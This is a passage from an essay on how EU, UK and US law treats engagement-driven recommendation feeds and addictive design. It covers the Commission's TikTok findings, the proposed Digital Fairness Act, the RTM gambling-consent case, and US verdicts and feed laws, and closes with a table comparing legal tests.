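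The findings of 6 November concern the ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when it concerns sadness, isolation or body image. According to the longer press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the user's choice to see less. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

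Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the EU's accusation against TikTok as its regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, which they considered harmful only when repeated. With help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, they analysed about 20,000 videos and internal documents, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents independent researchers from checking them. They said that choosing "not interested" stops working after a while, a harsher verdict than Kaplan and colleagues reached with automated accounts.

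TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Its spokesperson also said users have direct and intuitive control over what they see.

TikTok's own risk assessment supports part of the Commission's case. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 edition, in which TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video is allowed. TikTok rated the wider category of engagement risks as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

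To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is supposed to space out similar videos that are allowed. As Isola points out, removals don't show whether someone still gets a fifth allowed video on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people used its controls, which doesn't show that the controls worked.

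Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of the death of a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok was testing changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, and he belonged to a control group of about 10 percent of users from whom it had withheld them. Companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works. But a company that runs such a test already suspects a danger, so it would find it hard to claim later that it had merely misread its users.

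The Commission's November case comes closer than any earlier EU action to treating revealed preferences as unreliable evidence, but its legal basis is still harm to health. Its argument about sadness and body image would not apply to a feed that kept people watching cheerful videos they later considered a waste of an evening. The February case might apply to such a feed, because it rests on compulsive use.

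The proposed remedy also has weaknesses. Someone with an eating disorder may explicitly ask for more diet videos, and a feed that followed her stated preferences would provide them. Viewing time is often a sign of real interest, so ignoring it entirely would make the feed worse at finding videos that people are glad to have seen. Giving an explicit "no" priority over viewing time would correct the specific fault the Commission describes with less harm to the quality of recommendations.

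TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The investigation has also shaped the proposed KIDS Act of September 2026, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. How much this would change depends on how "solely" is interpreted, since the big platforms already include survey answers and estimates of quality in their formulas.

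### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country. The explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the old rules were conceived before the "data and attention economy". It lists addictive design and online profiling among the practices to tackle, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities for commercial purposes. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

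According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". The Commission's guidance on the old directive already suggested this. The change matters for video feeds because, if watching another video is a transactional decision, a practice that unfairly keeps someone watching can break consumer law even if the feed sells her nothing.

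The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from a person's circumstances as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, gives exhaustion, loneliness, distress and financial pressure as examples. She points out that companies can infer such weaknesses from behaviour and adapt to them. But Article 5(3) refers to circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might meet that standard, but ordinary tiredness at half past midnight probably wouldn't, even if an app had learned how much more the shopper buys when she is tired.

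Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike the rule in the Digital Services Act, it would cover a shop that sells its own coats. An annex would ban ten practices outright, and the Commission could add more without new legislation. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the ten include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they also include false claims of low stock. A truthful recommendation for a coat, shown at a carefully chosen hour, resembles none of these, so a regulator would have to rely on Article 10's general wording and argue about what "manipulate" means.

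### Limits on profiling

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when the trader knows with the same certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that neither article would oblige traders to process extra personal data to find out.

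That exemption protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason not to check whether their users are vulnerable. The shopping app's model may hold a number that tracks the shopper's weakness for bargains, even if nobody has labelled it. The company could profit from her weakness and truthfully say that it didn't know she was vulnerable. Her midnight taps are not obviously health data, although an inference that she had a compulsive buying disorder might be.

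Article 12 leaves out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which was part of the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment. The ban could have protected adults whose weakness shows only in their behaviour, such as how they scroll when unhappy. The argument against it is that a company can hardly avoid exploiting a weakness without first inferring it, which means collecting the sort of knowledge the law is meant to limit. A badly drafted ban might also stop a charity from advertising debt advice to people in debt.

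A narrower rule could avoid some of this by forbidding companies to use signs of distress or lapsed self-control as reasons to sell something. Companies would only have to test whether their models depended on such signals, without diagnosing anyone.

### An off switch, and who has to find it

Stanciuc reports that Article 17, on addictive features, would require services to let people disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. Domínguez de Olazábal gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples.

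Most of these concern how content arrives rather than how software selects it. Turning off autoplay would give consumers no say in what is recommended to them. The Commission had earlier asked the public about a control that would come closer to people's considered preferences. According to *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, one option in the consultation was to let consumers choose the criteria behind their recommendations.

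The Commission also considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. These are real drawbacks. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, for example, interruptions slightly harm people who have no trouble stopping. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, likewise advised the Commission in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) to balance consumer protection against competitiveness and the needs of the single market.

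Campaigners wanted the stricter default. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposed presuming that addictive design is unfair when it removes people's cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that people enjoy engaging services, but argues that this doesn't show they want companies to keep testing ways to hold them longer than they intended. She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and the public's irritation then became an argument against privacy law. She wants the final text to make clear that companies can't defend an already manipulative feature by offering an off switch.

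Public opinion gives her some support. In the Commission's 2025 consultation, 72 percent of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action*. Among those who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred that people opt in to such features. But the respondents were not a representative sample, and people who dislike addictive design had more reason to reply.

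The stronger argument for a default of "off" is that it is easier to correct if it turns out to be wrong for someone. A person who likes autoplay could restore it with one tap, whereas a person who dislikes it has to know that the switch exists, find it and use it, which they are least likely to do in the middle of a long session. The new rules would also stop companies from wearing people down with repeated requests to reverse a decision, which the annex bans. Even then, a switch that the shopper could reverse instantly would help her less than one with an overnight delay.

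Clear rules are also quicker to enforce. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* contrasts two cases against TikTok. When the company launched a programme that paid people for screen time, the Commission opened an investigation and TikTok soon withdrew the programme. The Commission had yet to decide an earlier case against TikTok, and the features under investigation in that case were still in place. EPC warns that users go on being harmed if every case can lead to years of litigation over whether harm was "significant" or manipulation "material".

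### Consent from someone who cannot stop

Data protection law uses a different test. Companies often need a person's consent to track her or send her marketing, and under UK and EU rules that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2025), the English High Court considered what this requires when the person has an addiction.

The claimant was a recovering compulsive gambler whom the court identified only as RTM. Sky Betting and Gaming, the trading name of Bonne Terre and a related company, had used cookies to track what he did, profiled him and sent him personalised marketing. He had accepted the cookies and the marketing by clicking through. He argued that he had not really consented because his compulsion had driven him to accept whatever he had to in order to bet.

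Mrs Justice Collins Rice agreed. She treated consent as having three elements: what the person actually thought and intended, the autonomy of their choice, and outward evidence such as a ticked box. RTM's gambling had damaged his ability to make a free decision about his data, so his clicks did not amount to consent, and the marketing and the profiling behind it were unlawful. On this reasoning, it did not matter whether the company knew about his condition. She stressed that her conclusion depended heavily on his particular circumstances.

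The obvious objection is that a company can't know its customers' state of mind. If two people tick the same box, one freely and one under compulsion, the company breaks the law only in the second case. A test based on what the company could reasonably have known would be more predictable, but it would have made RTM's claim depend on whether the company had looked for signs of addiction in records it was already using to sell to him.

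The judge asked whether the decision was really RTM's own, not what he would have wanted if he had been well. Her question is close to Frankfurt's about the unwilling addict. The shopper's position is weaker. She goes to work, pays her bills and resists the coats on most nights, so she would find it difficult to show that a habit had taken away her ability to consent to cookies.

### American juries and the First Amendment

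In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, and that this was a substantial factor in the harm to a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case under the state's consumer protection law. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and YouTube said it would appeal the Los Angeles one.

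The lawyers in Los Angeles concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care and whether its failure to do so caused harm, so the woman did not have to prove that she had wanted, on reflection, to watch something else. An adult who had lost many evenings to a platform without damage to her health would find it far harder to win.

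TikTok has since settled in Alabama. EU officials told Martin that the settlement does not go as deeply into the recommendation system as their own case does.

Under the US Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The relevant benefits are those of the practice in question, so it would not be enough for a platform to cite evidence that people value its service far more than their overuse harms them. A shopper may gain a great deal from being able to buy clothes online, but little or nothing from an app that shows her coats when she is tired.

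California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and neither law requires anyone to prove harm. The definition covers feeds that select posts using information about the user or her device, whether or not the user is addicted. It exempts posts that she has "expressly and unambiguously requested", for instance by following the person who posted them. These laws therefore let a child's stated preferences shape her feed while limiting the use of her revealed ones. A parent can lift the restriction, so the laws don't rely on the child's own considered preference.

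The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged such laws under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own content standards to decide what its feed carries. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, "giving them the content they appear to want".

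A platform has a stronger claim to constitutional protection as a speaker when it stresses its own editorial judgement than when it defends its feed as a reflection of its users' tastes. But if it stresses its own judgement, it can't so easily blame users for what the feed shows them.

In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds as a whole, reasoning that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how it works. The court blocked a separate rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because it singled out a particular kind of content. Platforms can still bring narrower challenges with evidence about their own algorithms, and people who want personalised feeds have a free-speech interest in what they receive.

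### Does any test refer to what people want on reflection?

The table shows what a regulator or claimant has to establish under each rule, and whether the user's own wishes matter.

| Rule | Distorted choice | Harm | The user's own wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | No | No | Which of the offered rankings she picks |
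| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | No | Risk of serious effects on well-being | Only as part of a remedy |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Significant and at least likely | No |
| 2005 directive, general test | Yes | No | What she would otherwise have decided |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Likely deception, manipulation or distortion | No | No |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 13 (proposed) | No | Reasonably likely | No |
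| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Foreseeable compulsive use | No | Whether she uses the switch |
| High Court in *RTM* | Consent that was not free | No | What he really intended |
| Negligence in the US | No | Yes | No |
| California and New York feed laws | No | No | Her express requests |

None of these rules makes a person's considered preference the standard. The phrase about a decision she "would not otherwise have taken" compares her decision with the one she would have made without the practice, not with the one she would have made after calm reflection. Suppose the shopper would have bought the same coat from a rival at midnight if her usual app had not shown it to her. The display didn't change her decision, so the practice passes the test, however much she regrets the coat. If the display had instead persuaded her to buy a winter coat that she needed and is still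 glad to have, it would have changed her decision, and only the requirement of impaired judgement would protect the company.

Lawmakers have good reasons to be cautious about enforcing considered preferences. A company has to know in advance whether it is complying, which is difficult when the preferences are partly hypothetical. If officials could fine a shop for failing to serve what its customers would want on reflection, they would have to decide what that was, and they might mistake their own tastes for the customers' better judgement. Legal tests based on harm avoid this problem, although they leave out people with small but real losses.

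Legislators could instead make users' explicit instructions to a company legally binding. The Amsterdam court did something similar when it required Meta to keep a user's choice of feed, and the Commission's complaint about TikTok's "not interested" button rests on the same idea. A company can read an instruction and a regulator can check whether the company followed it, although the instruction may be unwise or out of date.

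If the shopper had written to the app that she wanted to stop buying coats at night, her legal position would be somewhat stronger. Under the 2005 directive, one sign of aggressive selling is that a trader exploits a grave misfortune or circumstance "of which the trader is aware". Her message would establish that awareness, but she would still have to convince a court that her problem was grave enough.
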